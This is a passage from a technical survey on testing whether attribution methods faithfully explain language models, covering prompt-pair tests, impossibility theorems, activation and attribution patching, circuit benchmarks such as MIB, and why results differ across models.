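Zhou and colleagues recommend the last check and call it a "dry run". In a simpler version of their beer-review experiment, they changed every article to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the rest. Since the labels were random, a model that ignored the articles would be right about half the time. The trained model reached 97% on 1,000 test reviews, far too high to be chance, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. We can't explain that low weight by saying the model ignored them. A method's success in a dry run is less conclusive, because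 the model under study may work differently from the one in the trial.

### What a pass is worth

In a 12-word prompt, a method that ranks words at random puts the changed word first 1 time in 12. The probability of at least 4 hits in 10 pairs is then

Σ C(10, k) × (1/12)ᵏ × (11/12)¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.007

where k runs from 4 to 10 and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 10. So four hits are good evidence against random ranking, even though the method failed on the other six pairs. Three hits are much weaker evidence, with a probability of about 0.04. For signs, the probability of getting at least 15 right in 20 pairs by chance is about 0.02.

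Random ranking is a low standard, though. Suppose each prompt has four content words, the changed word is always one of them, and a program picks one at random without using the model. The program has a 1 in 4 chance of a hit on each pair, and it gets at least 4 hits in 10 about 22% of the time. Real methods may have biases that also produce hits. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes how attribution methods can favour certain positions or tokens, such as commas, depending on the method, the model and the random seed. If the changed word always comes late in the prompt, a method that favours late positions will score hits whether or not it is faithful. The tester can guard against this by varying the position of the changed word and by scoring simple programs on the same pairs.

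Trying many methods also makes a lucky result more likely. If nine methods all rank words independently at random, the chance that at least one gets 4 hits in 10 is about 6%.

A method that passes every pair in a small test set may still fail often on other pairs. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in 20 pairs is (1 − p)²⁰. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.14, so at 95% confidence, 20 passes rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 pairs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. A single failure in 20 pairs raises the limit from about 14% to about 22%.

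These figures assume that the pairs are independent and come from the kind of text the claim covers. Twenty versions of the trophy sentence with different nouns may all succeed for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one version would.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorems seem to show that no amount of testing could justify certain methods. The best known is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which considers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

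A user sees the scores for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that raising a feature slightly would increase the output or that it would decrease it. Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, taking the worst case over all such models. Sensitivity is the same for the second hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

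specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½, so it already reaches this limit.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature's value is 1, the reference is 0, and the user wants to know how the model's output changes between 0.9 and 1.1. Model A's output rises over that range and model B's falls. Between 0 and 0.9 the two models can take any shape, so we can choose shapes for which f(1) − f(0) is 0.5 in both. Completeness then requires both scores to be 0.5, so the user can't tell A from B by their scores.

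The proof's two main assumptions are that the reference gives some weight to values outside the range the user asks about, and that the class of possible models includes functions that bend as needed outside that range. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. The proof also treats features as continuous, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values.

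The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained models behave this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. None of the experiments used text.

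Later theorems concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally accurate models can use different features. A pair test on one fixed model avoids that conflict because it doesn't require the ranking to stay the same in other models.

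Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the measured effect, because the tester gets it by running the model, without any attribution. They prove that repeated runs can reliably answer questions about how a model responds to changes in its input, although this may take many runs. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in 10 pixels. A prompt pair needs only two runs because it tests one specific change.

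The theorem also doesn't directly cover the predicted effect, because it limits what a user can infer from scores at one input, while the prediction uses scores from both prompts. In the example with one feature, the scores at 1.1 and 0.9 are f(1.1) − f(0) and f(0.9) − f(0). Their difference is f(1.1) − f(0.9), which correctly separates A from B. But when words interact, the difference can be wrong, as in the earlier example where Integrated Gradients predicted no effect for a swap that lowered the output by 1. Using the partner prompt as the reference would break the theorem's assumption about the reference, but Integrated Gradients could then never fail the test.

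A method can therefore pass many pairs without contradicting the theorem. The passes are evidence that, on sentences like these, the model is not one for which the method fails. Without such evidence, or some other knowledge of the model, completeness and linearity give a user no reason to trust the score of a word that nobody has swapped.

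## Testing attributions to a model's internal parts

Attribution methods also score a model's internal parts. For example, a method might report that one of a layer's parallel attention heads does the most to make the model prefer "trophy" to "suitcase". Swapping "big" for "small" can't test this claim by itself, because the swap affects every computation that depends on the adjective. The tester has to change that head's output without intervening elsewhere in the run.

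### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching makes this change with values that the model computed on the two prompts of a pair. For the trophy pair, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the "big" prompt and record D, which is 3.
2. Run it on the "small" prompt, where D is −2, and save the head's output at every position.
3. Run the "big" prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved values. Let all later layers compute as usual.
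4. Record the new D. If it is 1.8, the head's effect is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2.

For any component c,

effect of c = D("big" prompt) − D("big" prompt with c's value from the "small" run)

Some results are known in advance. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so their activations at tokens before the adjective are identical in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. Patching the embedding of "big" turns the prompt into the "small" prompt, so its effect is always 5. The effects of other components depend on the model. They don't have to add up to 5, because components feed into one another and some can compensate for changes in others.

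The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion separate neuron values in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the separate runs with an estimate based on slopes:

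estimated effect of c = (c_big − c_small) · ∇_c D("big" prompt)

Here c_big and c_small are the component's values in the two runs, and ∇_c D is how D responds to a tiny change in c. Suppose a component's value is a single number, 2 in the "big" run and 0.5 in the "small" run, and ∇_c D is 0.6. The estimate is (2 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.9. If exact patching gives 1.2, the error is 0.3. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component.

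The prompt pair supplies both the two values in the formula and the exact effect for checking the estimate. Both calculations use the same replacement value and the same output, so a disagreement can't come from a mismatched reference input. One check needs no extra runs, because the exact effect for the embedding of the changed word is the already measured effect of 5. If attribution patching estimates 0.4 there, a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model responds to this swap.

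### Two causes of missed components

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In two of their prompt pairs, the prompts differ by one word. In the first pair, each prompt names a city, Barcelona or Beijing, and the model has to name its country. In the second pair, one prompt begins "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the answer is "Jessica". The other prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", which makes "Michael" the answer. The researchers measured the log-probability of the first prompt's answer and compared each component's rank under attribution patching with its rank under exact patching.

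On the city pair, attribution patching gave low ranks to many components of Pythia-12B that had large effects. Many of these were queries and keys, which are lists of numbers. An attention head compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and the softmax function turns the match scores into attention weights.

Attribution patching can miss an important key when the key's attention weight is saturated. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its match score relative to the others. Suppose s is 8 in the "big" run and −2 in the "small" run. Patching the key lowers its weight from nearly 1 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88 that redirects most of the head's attention. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.0003, so the straight-line estimate is a drop of about 0.003.

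Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key and using slopes only for the rest of the network. Doing so for every query and key takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the total is 0.2. If the slopes overstate the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

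The fix for this, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and calculates a new set of estimates each time, which takes one backward pass per layer. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct effect. GradDrop then averages the sizes of the estimates. Kramár and colleagues call the method with both fixes AtP\*.

The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is weaker than the evidence for saturation. In the three worst neuron misses that GradDrop corrected, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation, because a direct effect several times the total means that something cancelled most of it. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. Cancellation also varied from pair to pair, so GradDrop helped less in averages over many pairs.

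Attribution patching still found the most important components with less compute than the other approximations Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* improved on it. AtP\* did only slightly worse on a pair of unrelated passages. But they tested only how the methods ranked components, not whether the estimates had the right size. They also discarded the signs, so AtP\* can't show whether a component supports or opposes an answer.

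### A limit on the misses that remain

False alarms are easy to remove by running exact patching on the highest-ranked components. Misses are harder to find because they could be anywhere in the rest of the list, which may contain millions of components.

Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random sets of components. For each component n outside the top of the list, they compare the average effect of the sets that contain n with the average for those that don't. If the averages are 0.51 and 0.50, n's own effect is probably about 0.01.

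They then test the hypothesis that n's effect is at least some size θ. This reverses the usual statistical test, which starts by assuming that there is no effect. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |average with n − average without n|) / standard error

A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. They look for the smallest θ they can reject for every remaining component at a confidence level such as 99%. The result is a statement such as "no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above 0.1".

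The method assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up. Like exact patching, it can also miss components that duplicate each other. If two heads each supply enough information to produce "trophy", patching either one alone changes nothing, just as replacing "gorgeous" alone changed nothing in a review that also contained "seductive". Kramár and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, in which later components compensate for the patched one. A low limit therefore doesn't prove that the remaining components contribute nothing.

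### Errors in size

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far the estimates were from the exact effects. They took the five components with the largest exact effects, averaged the errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of exact effects across components. They also tested a correction that adds the curvature of the output:

corrected estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

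M is the output (here the log-probability of the correct next token), δ is the change in the component's value, and H contains the second derivatives of M. One can also apply the correction in several small steps, recomputing the slopes and curvatures at each step. The name tasks in the table resemble the Michael and Jessica pair, and the fact tasks require a factual completion.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
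|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

Across the models tested, attribution patching had errors of 15% to 22% on the name tasks and 42% to 69% on the fact tasks. The name tasks swap one name for another, while the fact tasks replace the third token with a random one from the vocabulary. This unnatural replacement may account for part of the difference, but the tasks also differ in other ways. On a third task, which also used random tokens, errors ranged from 7% to 44%.

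Several steps can help with the saturated key. At s = 8 the curve is flat, so its curvature is also close to zero. The one-step correction predicts a drop of 0.02 in the weight, but the true drop is 0.88. Five steps pass through the steep part of the curve and predict a drop of 0.95.

An error in the estimated size of a component's effect can also change which components a researcher studies. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. Earlier research had identified this head as one that detects repeated names. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

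Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to compute a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. The score can help a tester decide where to run exact patching, but it can't replace exact patching.

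They argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, so fixes like AtP\*, which they describe as local, must be incomplete. Their measurements support the first claim. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The criticism of AtP\* is less secure, because AtP\*'s GradDrop step acts on later layers, and they leave AtP\* out of their main comparison on the grounds that it scores different kinds of component.

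### Errors that repeat

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components have errors in the same direction on a single prompt. Their method patches a small, representative sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and shifts the remaining estimates by that amount. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

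With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, this method lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. It also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters. But the sample had to be representative. Calculating the shift from the components with the largest estimates raised the error in eight of nine settings. A tester who checks only those components may therefore misjudge the errors elsewhere.

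Errors also recur across prompts of the same task. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and their errors were similar from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many pairs may therefore not remove these errors, because it removes errors only if they vary in direction. For example, the attributions for the same few heads may be wrong in every one of a hundred versions of the Michael and Jessica sentence.

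A tester can correct recurring errors by measuring some of them first. On factual completions, corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But on the name task, the same procedure increased the error by 52% in one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, because it had taken its exact measurements mostly on components with large estimates, which made the sample unrepresentative.

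### From single components to circuits

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a good circuit, because the components may interact. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore test whole circuits in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Its models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

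Every prompt has a fixed partner, although some partners differ by more than one word. The test keeps the connections that a method ranks highest and gives all the others their values from the partner's run. It then calculates

f = (D(circuit) − D(nothing kept)) / (D(full model) − D(nothing kept))

When no connections are kept, the model computes its answer to the partner prompt, so the denominator is the measured effect of the pair. In the trophy example, if keeping 1% of the connections gives a D of 2, then f = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 80%. This resembles the retention score in ICE, but the replacement values come from a real prompt instead of broken text.

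MIB repeats the calculation for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarises the results in two scores:

CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

Here k is the share of connections kept. A high CPR means the method finds parts that push the model towards the right answer. A CMD near zero means the circuits behave like the full model, which is closer to what faithfulness requires.

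Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task, then measured how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the others. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 names, CMD | Qwen 2.5 names, CMD |
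|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| With Integrated Gradients, along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| With Integrated Gradients, along internal values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2, but on Qwen it did much worse than the methods that only approximate it. It also did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it changes one connection at a time, while the benchmark replaces many together. Leave-one-out had the same problem on deletion tests that removed words in blocks. Exact patching is therefore the right standard for claims about one component, but not about a set of them.

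*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data, and used a new way of selecting from the rest. Its CMD on the name task was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen, at least as good as the best existing methods. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Another team did well on CPR by averaging the scores of several methods.

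By September 2026, a method from Stanford led the official leaderboard. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for each component by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, replaces most of each low-scoring component's value with its value on the partner prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the remaining components favour the original answer.

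The leaderboard score is CPR, which makes the lead less informative about faithfulness than it seems. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means the circuits produce a much larger logit difference in favor of the right answer than the full model does, probably because they leave out parts that reduce this difference. Arora and colleagues trained their method to increase the logit difference, so it has an advantage on a score based on it.

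They acknowledge two other flaws in CPR. Very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor values at others, and large circuits dominate the total. Even a random ordering gets about 0.25 from circuits that keep at least half of the connections. They propose another score that measures how often a circuit still ranks the original answer higher and gives more weight to small circuits. Their standard method sometimes did slightly worse than Integrated Gradients on that score.

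A separate track of MIB tests whether methods can locate a specific concept, such as the carried digit in an addition. On this track, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were no better than the model's ordinary neurons. Attributions to SAE features need testing as much as attributions to neurons do, even though the features may have clearer labels.

### Sentence edits with a known answer

In the SHAP study with the mixed results on signs described earlier, Xie and Al-Moubayed test attributions to SAE features in GPT-2 Small. The SAE has 32,768 features at layer 7. Two small classifiers predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from the features at the last token. The linear classifier was right 76% of the time and the nonlinear one 74%.

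Besides SHAP, Xie and Al-Moubayed scored the features with Integrated Gradients and gradient × input (measured from a reference). They compared all three sets of scores with how much GPT-2's logit difference changed when they edited the features inside the model. An SAE doesn't reproduce the original values perfectly, so they compared each edited run with one that passed through the SAE unedited. Otherwise, they might have mistaken the SAE's error for the effect of a feature.

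For the nonlinear classifier, the methods' scores agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects of these interventions. The table gives the rank correlations across 116 features, calculated from the absolute values of the scores and effects.

| | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with SHAP | – | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Agreement with Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | – | 0.80 |
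| Agreement with measured effects | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 with measured effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Like SHAP, the other two methods did not reliably predict the direction of the effects.

SHAP's correlation with the measured effects also depended on the number of features tested. Under the same kind of intervention, it was −0.30 for a random sample of 20 features and 0.21 for all 116, so a researcher who tested only the sample could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

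A low correlation might mean that the attribution method is bad, or that the test is too insensitive to detect a good one. Ordinary reviews can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows in advance which features matter, so Xie and Al-Moubayed added the deletion and insertion pairs described earlier, in which the cause of the change is known. They deleted words only from sentences with a single sentiment word, because a second one could have preserved the sentiment. A typical insertion was "it was wonderful".

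First, they checked whether the edit moved GPT-2's output in the expected direction. Next, they measured how well the attribution scores separated features the edit changed from distractor features. Finally, they switched off each feature in the edited sentence to measure how much of the edit's effect it caused, and correlated the results with the scores.

| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
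| Output moved as expected | 77% | 70% |
| Changed features found, SHAP for the sentence (AUROC) | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| Changed features found, SHAP averaged over 2,000 sentences (AUROC) | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| Correlation with each feature's effect, SHAP for the sentence | 0.254 | 0.536 |
| Correlation with each feature's effect, averaged SHAP | 0.163 | 0.458 |

They had to avoid two mistakes in the second measurement. If they had used the original sentence as SHAP's reference, the scores would have been proportional to how much each feature changed, so SHAP would have found the changed features almost automatically. This is another form of the partner-prompt problem, so they used a fixed set of training sentences as the reference. If they had chosen the features with the highest average SHAP scores as distractors, the wrong answers would have had the highest scores by design, pushing the AUROC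 of those scores towards zero. They chose distractors at random instead.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. They conclude that attribution finds the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. They also warn that a feature may carry the sentiment even if switching off single features has no effect.

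There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. For a linear classifier, the SHAP score of feature j is

aⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the classifier's weight, xⱼ is the feature's value in the edited sentence, and μⱼ is its average value in the reference sentences. If deleting "wonderful" switches a feature off, xⱼ becomes 0 and the score becomes −wⱼμⱼ. The feature would get the same score if it had never been active. SHAP could be completely accurate about the edited sentence and still fail to show what the deletion had changed.

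Subtracting the scores for the two sentences would not test this fairly either, because the difference is wⱼ times the change in the feature, which repeats the first mistake. The correlations with each feature's effect on GPT-2 are more useful, because a feature can change without affecting the output.

The insertion result is also weaker than it looks, because the averaged SHAP scores, which are the same for every sentence, found the changed features just as well as scores calculated for each sentence. The added clause always has the same form and comes at the end, where Xie and Al-Moubayed read the features. It may therefore change many of the same features each time, so a fixed list would be enough to find them. In the deletion pairs, the sentiment word can be anywhere in the sentence, so position may explain some of the difference in results between the two edits.

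The pairs show that GPT-2's output can change when one word changes a prompt's sentiment, so an unresponsive output can't fully explain the poor results on deletions. But the experiment covers only one small model, one SAE, one layer and one task. It also doesn't test attribution patching, which would calculate scores from the gradients of GPT-2's own logit difference, the same quantity that the interventions measure.

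## Why a pass on one model does not carry over to another

An attribution depends on the model as well as on the prompt and the output. Gradient × input, for example, uses the same formula on every model, but the gradients depend on the model's weights. Whether those gradients predict the effect of a swap also depends on the weights, so a method can be faithful on one model but not on another.

### What changes from one model to the next

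Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose both choose "trophy" for the "big" prompt, but only the first model's answer depends on the adjective. The second chooses "trophy" whatever the adjective is. A method that always gives adjectives a high score would pass on the first model and give a false positive on the second.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far real models differ in this way. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes/no questions about short passages, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how much the logit difference between "yes" and "no" changed. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation between the two sets of changes, where 1 means one model's values perfectly predict the other's after rescaling.

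The median agreement between models was 0.45 for removed sentences and 0.17 for removed words. Repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or better, so noise can't explain much of the disagreement between models. On WinoGrande, a large set of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas, the median was 0.15. These figures compare measured effects and involve no attribution method, so even a perfect method would have to give different scores on different models.

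Chlenski and colleagues also report that models agree more on answers (0.72) than on what drives those answers (0.45). Much of that gap arises because competent models agree on which questions should be answered "yes". Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", agreement is 0.50 on answers and 0.43 on what drives them. Among the rest, it is 0.41 on answers and 0.43 on what drives them.

Models also differ in how they split words into tokens. One model may treat "suitcase" as a single token, while another splits it into "suit" and "case", so the tester has to choose how to combine the two scores. If the pieces score 1.5 each and another word scores 2, "suitcase" ranks first when the tester adds the scores and second when the tester takes the larger one.

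Saturation also depends on the model. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), gradient × input fails at x = 2. In a model where the word has the value 0.5, the method gives the correct effect, 0.5.

Some models also duplicate a computation that others carry out once. Patching one component at a time can detect the computation in a model with one copy but miss it in a model with duplicates, as with the two heads described earlier. Other difficulties are specific to an architecture, such as OLMoE's switching between experts.

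### Planted words in two kinds of classifier

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares attribution methods on two kinds of classifier trained to rely on known words. One is BERT, and the other is an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

The experiments used copies of real texts with invented tokens added, and those tokens decided the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a harder version, these tokens counted only if a third token was present. In another, the order of two tokens decided the label. The altered copies made each training set 20% larger. The texts were short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

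Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. The models averaged over 99.9% accuracy on test texts where only those tokens predicted the label. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts.

Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. The table gives the results for a single planted token.

| Method | LSTM: SST-2 | LSTM: IMDB | LSTM: toxicity | BERT: SST-2 | BERT: IMDB | BERT: toxicity |
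|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Gradient × input would have seemed trustworthy if tested only on the LSTM, but on BERT it missed the planted token in most of the short reviews. The length of the gradient, which ignores the sign and the input, did almost perfectly on BERT. But on the LSTM it struggled with the toxicity data, and when the label depended on two tokens, it typically found about half of those tokens.

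The methods' settings also affected precision. On BERT, using mask tokens as the reference for Integrated Gradients raised its precision on SST-2 from 0.29 to 0.71. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length cut precision on BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4.

With a zero reference, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient × input on all nine BERT tasks. This may be because BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before its first layer, so halving an embedding changes almost nothing. The output then barely changes along the line from zero to the real input, and every step on that line gives the same ranking, based on scores close to zero. If so, a single design choice makes both methods fail on BERT, and tests on the LSTM, which doesn't rescale embeddings this way, would not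 reveal the problem.

Even within one model, a method that succeeded on an easy case could fail on a harder one. On the LSTM, the precision of gradient × input fell from 1 to 0.35 on long reviews when the label depended on a token and its context. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the protocol for each new combination of task and model. They ran each experiment on only one trained copy of each model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance variation in training. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the contrast in gradient × input, which is large and consistent.

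### One base model, two kinds of training

Results can change between two versions of one model, as well as between networks as different as LSTMs and BERT. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) tests attribution methods on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned one version on each classification task. The other is Google's instruction-tuned version, which they used without further training.

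Their test measures how much of a text has to change before the model changes its answer:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour the model's answer over the runner-up.
2. The test masks the top 10%.
3. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with natural text that fits the runner-up.
4. If the answer doesn't flip, the test masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

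The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked over 200 texts, using an editor with 1.4 billion parameters. A lower percentage is better because a faithful method should need fewer changes.

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 |
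| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

On long reviews, the length of the gradient was the best method in the fine-tuned model, where it beat random order by about 15 points. In the instruction-tuned model, it beat random order by only 3 points, and gradient × input did best. On news topics, no method consistently beat random order in the instruction-tuned model.

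These averages understate the differences because a text whose answer never flipped counts as 50%. Integrated Gradients may have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps and a zero reference. But these settings were the same for both versions, so they can't by themselves explain why the leading methods lost most of their advantage.

The usefulness of a deletion test also depended on the model version. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. Replacing the important words with mask tokens produced unusual text in at most 0.5% of cases for the fine-tuned model, but in 93% to 99% for the instruction-tuned one. Using the editors instead produced unusual text in at most 11% of cases for the instruction-tuned model.

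In the fine-tuned model, the attribution methods ranked similarly whether words were deleted, masked or rewritten. In the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors agreed with one another. A tester who found masking harmless on the fine-tuned model would therefore have been wrong to assume the same of the instruction-tuned one. The low figure for the fine-tuned model also calls for some caution, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to detect odd text.

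### Scores on different scales

Comparing a method's raw scores on two models can mislead even when the attributions are perfect. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this for a common deletion score. For a text of N words, the score removes the words in ranked order and averages the fall in the output f:

score = (1/N) × Σᵢ [f(all words) − f(text without the first i words)]

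Edin and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest scores any ranking could get on four small models. Each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not, and all four words start out present.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3 max(x₃, x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 min(x₁, x₂) + 0.3 min(x₃, x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

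In the first two models, each word's true contribution is its weight. A perfect attribution scores 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second, only because the second model relies mostly on a single word. The last two rows show a worse problem for comparing models. The best possible ranking scores 0.60 when either word of a pair is enough, which is lower than the 0.65 that the worst possible ranking scores when both words are needed.

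The highest possible score varies just as widely among trained models. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible on the first model and poor on the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared such scores across models.

Their correction places each score between the limits for that model and text:

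normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits means trying every order in which the words can be removed, and a 12-word text has 479 million such orders. For longer texts, a search builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, though news articles needed 1,000. With five kept, a 100-word text took about a minute on one graphics processor.

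Normalising often changed which model had the more faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between the old and new orderings. A researcher who only wants to choose a method for one model can usually skip the correction. In comparisons between models, normalising doesn't fix the other faults of deletion tests, because how a model's output changes on broken text can affect the limits as well as the score.

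In tests with prompt pairs, a fixed error tolerance can hide differences in a method's relative accuracy between models. Suppose the trophy swap has a measured effect of 5 in one model and 2 in another, and a method's prediction is 1 too low in both. With a tolerance of 1, the method passes on both models, but its error is 20% of the effect in the first and 50% in the second. When comparing models, the tester should therefore also report the error as a share of the measured effect.

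### The Jacobian lens on other models

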